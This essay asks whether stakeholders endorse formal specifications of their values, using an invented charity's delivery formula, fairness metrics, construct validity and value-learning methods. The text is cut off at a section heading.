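# Whether Stakeholders Endorse the Formal Specifications of Their Values

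## From a stated value to a formal objective, and what endorsing it means

Value specification means turning what people care about into a form that a machine can use. The form may be a scoring formula, a logical rule, a written list of principles, or a model that engineers fit to people's choices. Each is a *specification*, an explicit or learned statement of what a system should aim at or respect. Its *stakeholders* are the people whose values it claims to describe and the people the resulting system affects. The problem predates the current interest in AI. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) traces it to the 1980s, when Batya Friedman and colleagues began to develop value sensitive design, a way of attending to values while software is being designed.

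People state their values in words like "fair" or "private", but software needs quantities and rules. Someone has to translate the words into that form, and the person who stated the value may not accept the result as what she meant.

### The food charity

Take an invented food charity with one van. Its volunteers agree that deliveries should be "fair", and they ask an engineer to write software that decides which areas the van visits first. He writes:

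score = area poverty rate (in percentage points) − 2 × distance (in km)

The van delivers to the highest-scoring area first and works down the list until the boxes run out. Hillside has a poverty rate of 30% and is 5 km from the depot, so it scores 30 − (2 × 5) = 20. Harbour has a poverty rate of 24% and is 1 km away, so it scores 24 − (2 × 1) = 22 and gets its delivery before Hillside. Each extra kilometre lowers an area's score by as much as a drop of two percentage points in its poverty rate, so an area 10 km further out needs a poverty rate 20 points higher to get the same score.

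None of the volunteers said any of that. They said "fair".

### From the word to the van

In 2013, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed the values hierarchy, a three-level tool for turning values into design requirements. The top level contains values, which describe in the most general terms what is good or desirable. The middle level contains norms, which state what respecting a value means in a given setting. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough for an engineer to build to.

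*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) describes a lecture in which Van de Poel used housing for hens as one of his examples. The value is animal welfare, and one norm derived from it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. Someone devoted to animal welfare can see how the floor requirement serves that value but might still refuse to call it welfare, since 450 cm² is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4. A listener asked whether a designer who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel granted that the question matters morally and that his method does not cover it.

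The figure 450 cannot be deduced from the phrase "animal welfare." In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) stress that moving from a higher level to a lower one is not a deduction, and they illustrate this with privacy. In one setting, stakeholders may read privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Engineers then turn consent into an explicit opt-in, and confidentiality into encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. In another setting, the same three norms may be insufficient or irrelevant. People want the lower element *for the sake of* the higher one, which is what links them. The lower element may be a means to the higher, a goal that contributes to it, something that enables it without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle.

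The hierarchy also works from the bottom up, by asking what each requirement is for the sake of. The charity's formula includes the poverty rate so that food reaches the people who most need it, which serves fairness. If the engineer were honest, he would say it includes distance to save fuel and the volunteers' evenings. One could argue that short trips enable fairness, because the saved fuel pays for more deliveries. One could also argue that thrift is a separate concern, which he has traded off against fairness inside a single number that everybody will call the fairness score. Working up the hierarchy raises this question but does not settle which reading is right.

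Going from a value to a norm involves a further step, which Van de Poel calls *conceptualizing* the value. This means clarifying what the value is, more or less regardless of setting, and he separates it from *specifying* the value for a particular design. In his example of a health app, if privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If privacy is control, the app needs an interface where users can decide who sees what and change their minds. If privacy means that information flows only where it is fitting, such as to one's doctor but not to one's employer, then somebody has to establish those norms before anyone writes code. The Delft report objects that the usual hierarchy leaves this step out, and adds a fourth level for it. The charity example shows why the level is needed. "Fair" could mean that the neediest come first, that every household gets the same, or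 that areas take turns, and the engineer chose the first meaning without noticing the others.

| Step | What someone decides | At the charity | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | What the system should answer to | Deliveries should be "fair" | The volunteers |
| Conception | What the word means | The neediest come first | The engineer, unawares |
| Norms | What that asks for in this setting | Serve poorer areas first; keep trips short | The engineer |
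| Requirements | Which measures, in what formula, with what weights | Poverty rate, kilometres, the number 2 | The engineer |
| Behaviour | What happens in use | Harbour before Hillside | The engineer, the driver, and whoever compiled the poverty figures |

Van de Poel would have designers, clients and stakeholders deliberate together about which values there is reason to pursue. He does not want designers or their clients to settle moral questions on their own, but he also does not take stakeholders' statements at face value, since people sometimes find it important to treat others worse because of their race or sex. Deliberating together takes time. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, which describes a session on putting shared values for digital technology into practice, gives two options, which are to invite every interest group or to let a smaller group do the work and record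 each decision. The record lets outsiders hold the smaller group to account, but it does not mean that they share the group's interpretation of "fair".

Engineers can also hand over part of the requirements row. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning (training a system by numerical reward). The procedure produces a weighted sum, like the charity's formula. The designer first lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters, until "avoid tolls" has become "minimize cost". The designer then finds a measurable proxy for each objective, such as trip cost in dollars, or peak acceleration as a stand-in for collisions. After dropping measures that other measures already account for, the designer fits the weights by asking someone to choose between made-up alternatives.

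At the charity such a question might be: Hillside or Harbour? Write *p* for the weight on poverty and *d* for the weight on distance. A volunteer who answers "Hillside" has told the engineer that

30*p* − 5*d* ≥ 24*p* − 1*d*, so 6*p* ≥ 4*d*, so *d*/*p* ≤ 1.5.

His exchange rate of 2 is ruled out. The next question is set near the middle of the remaining range, and each answer narrows the range further until it is narrow enough. The volunteer therefore makes a decision that the engineer would otherwise have made. Shi and Knox advertise that the remaining weights never conflict with her answers, but this is because every question divides the remaining range at a point inside it, so some weights remain whichever way she answers. A volunteer who answered by tossing a coin would get an equally consistent formula. The questions also start only after somebody has chosen the two measures, so none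 of her answers can add turn-taking to the formula.

Often nobody writes a formula. *How to specify an alignment target* divides the work of specifying an AI system's target into a high-level idea for the author's own circle, a detailed specification for society at large, and a trainable encoding for the AI. A detailed specification lets outsiders argue about the target's merits. Anthropic skipped that step in its early work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant and had crowd workers rate the model's responses instead. Those ratings, along with some other training data, determined what "helpful" came to mean. The charity could likewise have volunteers choose between pairs of routes for a month and fit a model to their choices. Whoever picked the volunteers and the pairs would then decide the objective.

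### What endorsement is

A stakeholder *endorses* a specification when she accepts it as a correct statement of what she values. She is judging its content, and she could have rejected it. For example, a volunteer endorses the formula if she looks at its exchange rate between poverty and kilometres and agrees that this is what being fair with one van means.

In AI research, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) makes this demand when it argues that the values behind a model should be legitimate, meaning that the people the model affects should "recognize and endorse" them. The paper borrows the philosopher Charles Taylor's account of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend wants it to be open and intimate, but only the intimacy expresses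 something she cherishes. On this account, the charity's distance term seems much like the requirement that the restaurant be open. A volunteer may think the term sensible and still deny that it belongs in a statement of her values.

She may also endorse something today and reject it after learning more and thinking it over, which is why philosophers speak separately of *reflective* endorsement. But even unreflective endorsement differs from several things that are easier to collect.

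A model can predict a person's choices accurately without describing values she endorses. Suppose a volunteer has planned the rounds by hand for two years, and the engineer fits a model to her choices. It predicts nine in ten of them, partly because it has learned a negative weight on areas with many recent immigrants. She had no idea that she was passing these areas over. When the engineer shows her the weight, she is appalled and rejects the model as an account of what she values.

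In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns from how people interact with friends' posts, while People You May Know learns from whom they choose as friends. News Feed was less likely to show white users posts from their Black friends, but the researchers could detect no such bias in the friend suggestions. Users reported acting more automatically when scrolling through posts, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, and similar results held in India, with religion in place of race. The two products differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that automatic behaviour is the cause, but it gives reason to be wary of inferring values from quick choices. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward function matches a stakeholder's preferences, but warns that the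 result may mislead if the preferences she supplies do not reflect her true beliefs.

People can also endorse a rule that does not accurately describe their behaviour. Another volunteer holds that poverty alone should settle the order, but when she plans the route herself, she ends most rounds near her own house. A model of her behaviour would leave out the rule she endorses. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a similar gap. People named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted an AI's help with writing, but urgency did not predict their choices.

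The writing study offers one explanation for such a gap, which is that people give the more respectable reason, since wanting to avoid mental effort sounds worse than being pressed for time. If the volunteer is doing this, she doesn't really hold her stated rule, and the model describes her values more accurately. But she may equally hold the rule sincerely and fall short of it, as people do with most good rules. The data on her routes look the same either way, so the engineer would have to ask her something further, such as whether she would want the software to copy her detours.

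Consent also differs from endorsement. The engineer circulates the formula with a form, and a volunteer signs without working out what the 2 does, because she trusts him and has little time before the van leaves at six. Her signature permits him to use the formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula states what she values, because she has formed no view on that. Better information would make her consent informed, but she still might not endorse the formula. She might understand it perfectly, think the distance penalty too harsh, and sign anyway because otherwise there would be no deliveries this week.

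A volunteer may also accept a formula she disagrees with because she lost a vote. Suppose she argues for a distance weight of 1, but the group votes nine to six for a weight of 2. She accepts the result because everyone had a say, and because she would rather have food going out under a rule she thinks wrong than spend another month in meetings. She approves of the procedure, but if asked, she would say the formula does not express what fairness means to her.

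Surveys can easily blur this distinction. Klingefjord and colleagues tried their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, on 500 Americans, and 89% called the collective result fair, even if the group had not voted their own value the wisest. That is a good sign for a group that has to act together, but the outvoted volunteer would have given the same answer. Van de Poel describes a related situation, in which stakeholders agree on requirements while still disagreeing about the underlying values. He thinks well of such agreement when people reach it by deliberating, but he is warier of negotiated compromise, which may mostly reflect who had power.

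Satisfaction with outcomes is the loosest of these. A volunteer whose mother lives in Harbour may be happy with the rounds without ever asking what the score measures. Another may think the formula is exactly right but be unhappy with the results in a week when snow keeps the van in the depot.

### Formula, process, behaviour

So far we have discussed only whether stakeholders endorse the formula. A stakeholder can also judge the process that produced it and what the finished system does, and she may approve of one but not another. For example, a volunteer might agree with the formula but resent that the engineer wrote it alone one night. She might also be dismayed by where the van goes, because the poverty figures are seven years old and Hillside has changed since.

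Checking a system's behaviour is no substitute for checking the formula it follows. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) splits the oversight of an AI system into two stages. In the interpretation stage, people turn values into norms concrete enough that fulfilling the norm counts as adhering to the value, and then turn the norms into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, they check the inputs and outputs against those requirements. This lets them check a system that nobody can see inside, but it won't reveal a mistake made in the interpretation stage. If it was never fair to mark down remote areas, an inspector could check the van for years and find no fault, because the van follows the formula correctly.

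Approving the formula also doesn't settle anything about the van. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that a system can include the content of people's norms, as text or as a formula, and still not be aligned with them. Van de Poel asks for prototypes to test whether a design realizes the intended value when people use it properly, and for monitoring afterwards because some consequences appear only in use.

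People may not notice some of what they value until a system is in use. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss robots that lift patients out of bed. The goal is to move the patient safely into a wheelchair, but when a human carer does this, it also builds a bond that helps patients to be honest about their symptoms. Similarly, a volunteer who delivers food notices whether the person at the door is all right. Software that packs the day with stops could end that, and nobody reading the formula beforehand would have thought to object, because the formula has no term for it.

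A learned preference model gives stakeholders fewer things to endorse, because it has no text to read, only a large set of fitted numbers and the ratings behind them. Klingefjord and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which values any one rating reflects. Stakeholders can still judge how the engineers collected the ratings and how the system behaves, but they can't read a statement of their values and find that it is wrong before the system acts.

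Klingefjord and colleagues apply the phrase "recognize and endorse" to the values that go into a model, so their criterion concerns the text. When they explain legitimacy, they turn to the other two objects. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe that it drew on the right people and counted their views properly, and output legitimacy if its outcomes compare well with those of other processes and look like good compromises. Some of their evidence also concerns the process rather than the text, such as the finding that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by it. A survey question closer to the criterion asked whether the values people had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and participants overwhelmingly agreed that they did. But the criterion covers all the values that shape the model, including those that other people supplied. Klingefjord and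 colleagues also left the training of a model to future work, so their participants had no finished system to judge.

The criterion also requires the endorsement of everyone the model affects, including people who did not take part. The design literature calls people who use a technology its direct stakeholders, and people who are affected by it without using it its indirect stakeholders. At the charity, the volunteers are direct stakeholders and the households in Hillside are indirect ones. The engineer has not asked the households what they would call fair.

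## When a formula still means what the value word meant

If the engineer did ask the households, he would collect more opinions about what is fair, but he would still have to replace "fair" with something exact. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one for a stated purpose. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales because they live in water, with a narrower concept that excludes them. In another, physicists replaced "warm" with temperature.

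Carnap set four requirements. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences. It must be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It must be fruitful, which for him meant that it lets people state many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

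The charity's score is exact and simple. Nobody will discover laws with it, so its closest equivalent to fruitfulness is helping to get the van loaded on time. Similarity is harder to judge. The engineer could take twenty past rounds that the volunteers called fair or unfair and count how often the score agrees with them. But Carnap asked for a match in "most" cases without giving a figure, and usefulness can outweigh resemblance, as it did when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

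Carnap also held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory for its purpose, but not true or false. Whether the score is satisfactory therefore depends on whose purpose we consider. The volunteers want an order of visits that stops them quarrelling, but a household in Hillside may use the word "unfair" to complain about always coming last, and the score doesn't help with that.

### Changing the subject

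P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that an exact replacement changes the subject. Somebody puzzled by an everyday concept wants to know how that concept works, and she would learn about something else from a scientific substitute. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that she wishes she understood the human heart. Similarly, the household might complain that coming last every week isn't fair, and the engineer might answer that Hillside scored 20 and Harbour scored 22, which is correct but doesn't address the complaint.

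Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that a special tool often does a particular job better. This is a good reply when everyone wants the same job done. Strawson accepted exact concepts in science but doubted that they could resolve puzzles about the concepts people live by. The charity claims to have captured one of those concepts.

Philosophers who work on *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate improvement of concepts, have given several answers to Strawson's objection. Herman Cappelen, in *Fixing Language* (2018), argues that topics are coarser than exact meanings, so what a word covers can change without its users changing the topic. On this view, people who argued about marriage before and after the law admitted same-sex couples were arguing about the same institution. Michael Prinzing, in *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018), counts a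 revised concept as continuing the old one if it serves the same function. Jennifer Nado thinks that conceptual engineers should worry less about continuity and more about whether the new concept serves its purpose well.

None of these views is enough to establish that the charity's stakeholders endorse its score. On Cappelen's view the score is probably still about fairness, but so is a rule that areas take turns, and a volunteer can accept one and reject the other. Staying on topic is therefore necessary for endorsement but too easy to be enough. Prinzing's test is stricter. If one of the jobs of "fair" is to let people at the end of the queue object, a score that leaves them no grounds for objecting no longer does everything the word did. Nado's advice would suit an engineer who is willing to rename his number "delivery priority" and claim nothing about anyone's values. I suspect few organisations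 would like that, because people who haven't looked at the number accept it because it is called "fair".

### Words that describe and judge at once

"Fair" is harder to capture in a formula than "fish" because someone who calls a round unfair is both describing and criticising it. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called such concepts *thick*, and his examples include treachery, brutality and courage. A thin concept, such as "good" or "wrong", evaluates a thing but barely describes it. The terms in a scoring formula, such as kilometres and poverty rates, only describe. Whether a formula can capture a thick concept therefore depends on whether anyone can state the concept's descriptive part without the evaluation.

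R. M. Hare thought that what a value word describes can be separated from the attitude it expresses. On his view, "cruel" combines a description, roughly that someone deliberately causes suffering, with an attitude of disapproval. If he is right, an engineer could program the description and leave the disapproval to people.

John McDowell denied this in the early 1980s. An outsider might try to learn how a community uses "cruel" by listing features of the acts it calls cruel, without understanding why its members care about them. McDowell argued that those acts need not share any feature that can be described in neutral terms. A surgeon who has to set a bone without anaesthetic causes great pain but isn't cruel, while a remark that hardly stings may be. The outsider's list might fit every past case and still fail on the next one, because the insiders group the cases by what they care about.

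Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed a middle course in 2009. They suggested that some thick concepts do describe things, but incompletely. Calling a distribution just means that it is good because of certain features of how it shares things out, without specifying those features. This separates the evaluation from the description in theory, but nobody can fill in the missing features without deciding which ones make a distribution good, so the engineer who fills them in is making a value judgement.

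While the cases stay familiar, he could reasonably reply that he only needs a definition of fairness that works for one van in one town. If a flood cuts off Harbour for three weeks, he will need somebody who knows what the score was for.

### Making the measure together

In *Democratising Measurement* (2022), Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian discuss who should make the value judgements in measures of wellbeing, which governments use to set policy. To say that someone is doing well is partly to approve of how her life is going, so a wellbeing scale contains a judgement about what makes a life go well. Researchers can treat "wellbeing" as a technical term and say they don't mean it in the everyday sense, make the value judgement themselves, or leave it to a legitimate political process that includes the people with a stake in the research. Alexandrova and Fabian argue that the last option is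 the responsible one, especially when the measure will guide public policy, because scientists have no special authority over value judgements.

They tried it with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted an account of what it means for people in financial hardship to thrive. The two researchers developed one jointly with the charity's staff and people who had been through such hardship. The researchers knew the existing theories and measures, the staff knew what the charity could act on, and the people with experience of hardship knew what it is like to live with too little money.

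Alexandrova and Fabian offer the case as evidence that joint production is feasible. It is good evidence of that, but it doesn't show that the charity's other clients would recognise the account as theirs. The argument from legitimacy concerns only the process, and a client could approve of the process and still find that "thriving", as the group defined it, leaves out what she cares about most. A more direct argument for the content is that people who have been poor know things about hardship that a researcher would have missed. That argument favours choosing participants for what they know, and they may not be the same people who make the process representative.

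### Seven questions about a measure

A measure has *construct validity* to the degree that it captures what it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological tests, which measure things that can't be observed directly, such as anxiety. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied it to computer systems. They argue that many harms from these systems come from a mismatch between a concept and the quantity engineers measure in its place, and that computer scientists tend to overlook the mismatch because they treat the two as the same thing.

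They divide construct validity into seven aspects and insist that it always comes in degrees. The cases below are theirs.

| Aspect | What one asks of the measure | A case that raises doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does it cover what belongs to the concept, and only that? | A risk score treats arrests as crimes, so it counts false arrests and misses crimes without an arrest |
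| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents got a low score |
| Discriminant | Is it picking up something else? | A program chose patients for extra care by predicted cost, and only 18% of those it chose were Black |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it leaves out? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
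| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people already have reason to believe about the concept? | Income is a poor guide to the social position, and so the health, of students from wealthy families |
| Consequential | What does using it do to the world? | Schools taught to the test, and districts fired teachers over doubtful scores |

The hospital case shows how a measure that looks harmless can fail. The designers wanted to find the patients who most needed care, and they used the cost of care to measure need. But a patient who has trouble getting to a doctor can cost little even when she is very ill. Black patients cost less than white patients with comparable needs, so the program passed them over. Testing how accurately the program predicted costs would not have revealed this problem.

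Statisticians can answer some of the seven questions, but others need answers from the people concerned. Whether a result looks plausible depends on who is looking. A volunteer may see nothing odd in a list that puts Hillside last five weeks running, while a Hillside household would notice at once. The question about consequences concerns the sort of world people wish to live in, and Jacobs and Wallach say that people should not use a measure where it would compromise values they wish to uphold.

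Content validity is hard to establish for fairness because fairness is what Jacobs and Wallach call an *essentially contested* construct, one with several meanings that vary with the setting and sometimes conflict. Some traditions in social science would require everyone to agree on one meaning before measuring anything. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical and ask only that the people who build the measure state which meaning they have in mind. That would improve on what the charity's engineer did, since he never noticed that he had chosen a meaning. But it also limits what validation can do for a stakeholder. If the charity declares that "fair" means neediest first, an expert could test the score on all seven counts and pass it. A household that takes "fair" to mean turn-taking would learn only that the score is a good measure of a meaning it doesn't share.

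*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' output, to examine whether the grades measure what they are meant to measure. This matters here because a model's rating can replace the opinion of a person who might have objected.

### Which formula is fairness?

A hypothetical bank lends to two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people would default if they got a loan, and in group B, 20 would. The bank has a rule that flags applicants as risky.

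| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Precision: share of flags that are correct | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Hit rate: share of defaulters flagged | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate: share of harmless people flagged | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

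The bank is right that flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups, and that it flags the same share of defaulters in each. But a woman in group A who would have repaid in full can also correctly object that creditworthy applicants in her group are four times as likely to be turned away as those in group B.

The bank didn't have to be careless or prejudiced for this to happen. At 80% precision, every four correct flags come with one false alarm. The number of correct flags is the hit rate times the number of defaulters. Dividing the false alarms by the number of people who would repay gives

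false-alarm rate = hit rate × (1 − precision)/precision × (defaulters/repayers).

For group A that is 0.8 × 0.25 × 50/50 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.8 × 0.25 × 20/80 = 0.05. The groups differ only in the last factor, which depends on the borrowers, not on the rule. As long as that factor differs, no rule can equalise all three measures unless it never raises a false alarm or never catches a defaulter.

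The bank could give up equal precision instead. Suppose a second rule flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of harmless people in each group. In group A it flags 45 people, 40 of them correctly (89%). In group B it flags 24, 16 of them correctly (67%). Harmless people now have the same chance of being flagged in either group. But a flag in group B is three times as likely to be wrong as a flag in group A, so a loan officer who treats all flags alike is harder on group B than the evidence warrants.

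A well-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Angwin and her colleagues showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind it, answered that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Several papers then proved that a program of this kind can't meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides had different ideas of what fairness is, rather than rival measurements of the same idea. In their view, arguing in mathematics hid a choice of values from the people it would affect most.

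I think that is right about the core of the dispute, but part of the dispute is factual. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in rates that makes the two demands incompatible comes from how reoffending is measured. Better data might reduce the conflict, but it wouldn't settle which demand to give up if some difference remained.

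Mathematics can show which combinations of formulas are possible, but not who may say which formula is fairness. The bank may say which formula it uses and argue for it. It has a decent argument, since a flag that meant different things for different groups would mislead its own staff. But the bank can't declare on its own that this formula is what its borrowers mean by "fair".

A borrower might reject every row of the table. She may think the bank should treat similar people similarly and ignore groups. Computer scientists have a formula for that too, but it needs a measure of how similar two people are. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who proposed the idea, wrote that this measure could be the best approximation "as agreed upon by society". Jacobs and Wallach point out that reaching such agreement takes much more work than the phrase suggests. Or she may want to know why half her group can't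 repay. Formulas that compare error rates cover only a single system and have no term for an injustice that existed before it was built.

### Values as scores and trees

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and use "preferences" in their place. A smaller line of work defines values formally enough for a program to reason with them.

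In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) treat a value as a preference between states of the world. For each person and each value, a number between −1 and 1 measures how much better or worse one state is than another with respect to that value. Someone who values equality between men and women gives a positive number to a move from unequal pay to equal pay. Rules of conduct, which they call norms, change what happens when people act. A norm's alignment with a value is the average of these numbers over every step of every course of events that the norm makes possible.

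Suppose the charity considers a norm that no area may come first two weeks in a row, and that events could then follow either of two courses, each lasting two weeks. One volunteer rates the steps of the first course +0.6 and −0.2 for fairness, and the steps of the second +0.4 and 0. Her ratings sum to 0.8 over four steps, so the norm's alignment with fairness is 0.2 for her. Another volunteer, who thinks need should always come first, might arrive at −0.2. If the charity averages the two results, as the paper suggests one could, it gets 0, the same as it would get from two indifferent volunteers.

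Every number in the model records a particular person's judgement, but the model uses the word "fairness" only as a label. The label gets its content from the link between facts about the world, such as who got paid what, and the person's preferences. Sierra and colleagues say that preferences must depend on such facts, but they leave the function that connects them to future work. At the charity, the engineer's 2 would go in that function.

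*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a branching diagram that links a general concept at the top, through more specific concepts, to properties at the bottom that a computer can check. Each item has a number for its importance. The paper's example is uHelp, an app for asking one's social network for everyday help. A group of single parents didn't want members who kept asking for help and never offered it, so for them fairness meant balanced give and take. Then a community that supports older people considered the app. Its older members would ask for help without volunteering, and nobody wanted to hold that against them, so fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The diagram includes both meanings under fairness, and each community gives zero importance to the properties it doesn't want.

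This is about as good an answer to Strawson as a data structure can give. Anyone can trace a property upwards and see which idea of fairness it serves. The weak point is at the bottom, where, as Osman and d’Inverno note, stakeholders agree on the concepts and engineers define the properties. For give and take, the rule in words is that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. The printed property is

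requests/offers > 1,

which holds when somebody asks for *more* than they offer. The paper's formula for how well a member satisfies the property goes the same way. If the highest ratio it allows for is 10, a member who asks ten times and offers once gets a perfect score of 1, while a member who asks twice and offers eight times gets −0.75. Osman and d’Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, a longer account of the same model, print the same property.

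The fraction is surely upside down by mistake, and inverting it would fix the formula. Any of the single parents would have objected to the formula as written, because it rewards exactly the people they wanted to keep out. But under the division of labour they have no occasion to look at it, so a person could endorse every word in the diagram and get the opposite of what she endorsed.

A formal property can fit the wording of a value and still turn out to be the wrong one. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app first compares a member's requests with the number of times she was chosen to help. Some members volunteer repeatedly but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for anything. The designers then count offers to help instead. Both versions fit the phrase "balanced give and take", and the designers can see only once the app is in use that the first punishes people for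 being unpopular.

### One meaning for everybody

Writing such properties by hand is slow, and some researchers would rather have a program learn them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step method. First, experts compare options with respect to one value at a time, and the program learns from these comparisons what each value word means in a given setting, which the paper calls its *grounding*. The program then infers from a particular person's choices how much weight she gives to each value.

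The paper's running example has two routes for a car trip. The route through the centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the centre at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the motorway, although it is less efficient and she gives efficiency more weight. As the paper warns, the weights depend on the units of the scores, so "twice as important" means little to anyone who doesn't know how the program measures efficiency.

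The method assumes, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge, that everyone understands each value word in roughly the same way and that people differ only in the weight they give each value. They cite fairness, with its two uHelp meanings, as a word for which the assumption can fail, and medicine as a field where people largely agree on what the words mean. They conclude that the assumption can't be considered valid for heterogeneous societies, such as multicultural ones.

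The researchers' tests could not have exposed the problem, because they built all the agents in each simulation to share one grounding. In two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers, the learned models predicted the agents' preferences with at least 95% accuracy. This shows that the method can recover weights when everybody means the same thing, although in the driving simulation different weights sometimes explained the same choices, a problem related to the indeterminacy of translation.

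When the assumption is false, the charity's program can misdescribe a volunteer's values. The program has learned from experts that "fair" means neediest first. One volunteer cares about fairness more than anything else, but to her it means that areas take turns, so she keeps choosing routes that skip the poorest area because it came first last week. The program can explain her choices only by weights, so it infers that fairness matters little to her. She would be very unlikely to endorse that description, because her disagreement is about what fairness means.

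*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption. Each person says which of two options is better with respect to each value, as well as which she prefers overall, so the data at least reflect what she means by each value. The program then looks for one shared meaning for each value and sorts people into groups that weight the values differently. This still assumes that people nearly agree on meanings, but the paper defines a measure of how closely they agree. For one value, the *coherence* of a proposed shared meaning is 1 minus the share of comparisons on which it differs from a person's own answers, averaged across people.

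Suppose that six of ten volunteers mean neediest first, four mean taking turns, and the two meanings disagree on half of all comparisons. If the program adopts neediest first, the six never differ from it and the four differ on half of their comparisons, so the average disagreement is 0.2 and coherence is 0.8. Coherence would also be 0.8 if all ten volunteers meant neediest first and each made mistakes on one comparison in five, even though the program would then overrule nobody's idea of fairness instead of four people's. The paper also averages coherence across values. If the charity had three other values on which everybody agreed perfectly, the average would be (0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.95, which looks very much like consensus.

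An engineer could avoid this by reporting coherence separately for each value and person, and by asking the four what they had in mind. He could also let each group keep its own grounding as well as its own weights, but then the weights would no longer be comparable across groups, which is the reason Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give for wanting a shared meaning. If one group gives "fairness" a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.3, and they mean different things by the word, nobody can conclude that the first group cares about fairness more.

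## Learning values from behaviour and the indeterminacy of translation

A volunteer who uses "fair" to mean taking turns can say so, but a program that learns only from her choices has to infer the purpose of each choice. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine examined a similar problem in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that nobody has translated before, with no interpreter or related language to help her. She can observe only what people say and do, and what is happening around them at the time. Quine called her task *radical translation*.

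### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

A rabbit runs past and a local says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she learns the signs for yes and no, says "gavagai?" on various occasions, and finds that people agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when none is. But she still can't tell whether the word refers to rabbits, to attached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, because wherever one of these is present, the other two are too. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it.

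The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to rule out that "gavagai" means a rabbit part. But she has also had to guess which local phrase means "is the same as". If the phrase really means "belongs to the same animal as", speakers who use "gavagai" for rabbit parts would also say yes. Whenever evidence counts against one entry in her translation manual, she can keep that entry by changing another.

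Quine concluded that two linguists could write translation manuals that both fit everything the locals say or are disposed to say, even though each contains translations the other linguist would reject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this thesis sceptical because it implies that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

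Gareth Evans argued against Quine in 1975 that the linguist should look at how words combine. If people say "white gavagai" of a white rabbit but not of a brown one with a white foot, translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" explains this better than translating it as "rabbit part". A defender of Quine can retranslate "white" as "part of a white animal", but this makes the translation manual clumsier. The two sides then disagree about whether being clumsy makes the manual false.

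### Charity, twice

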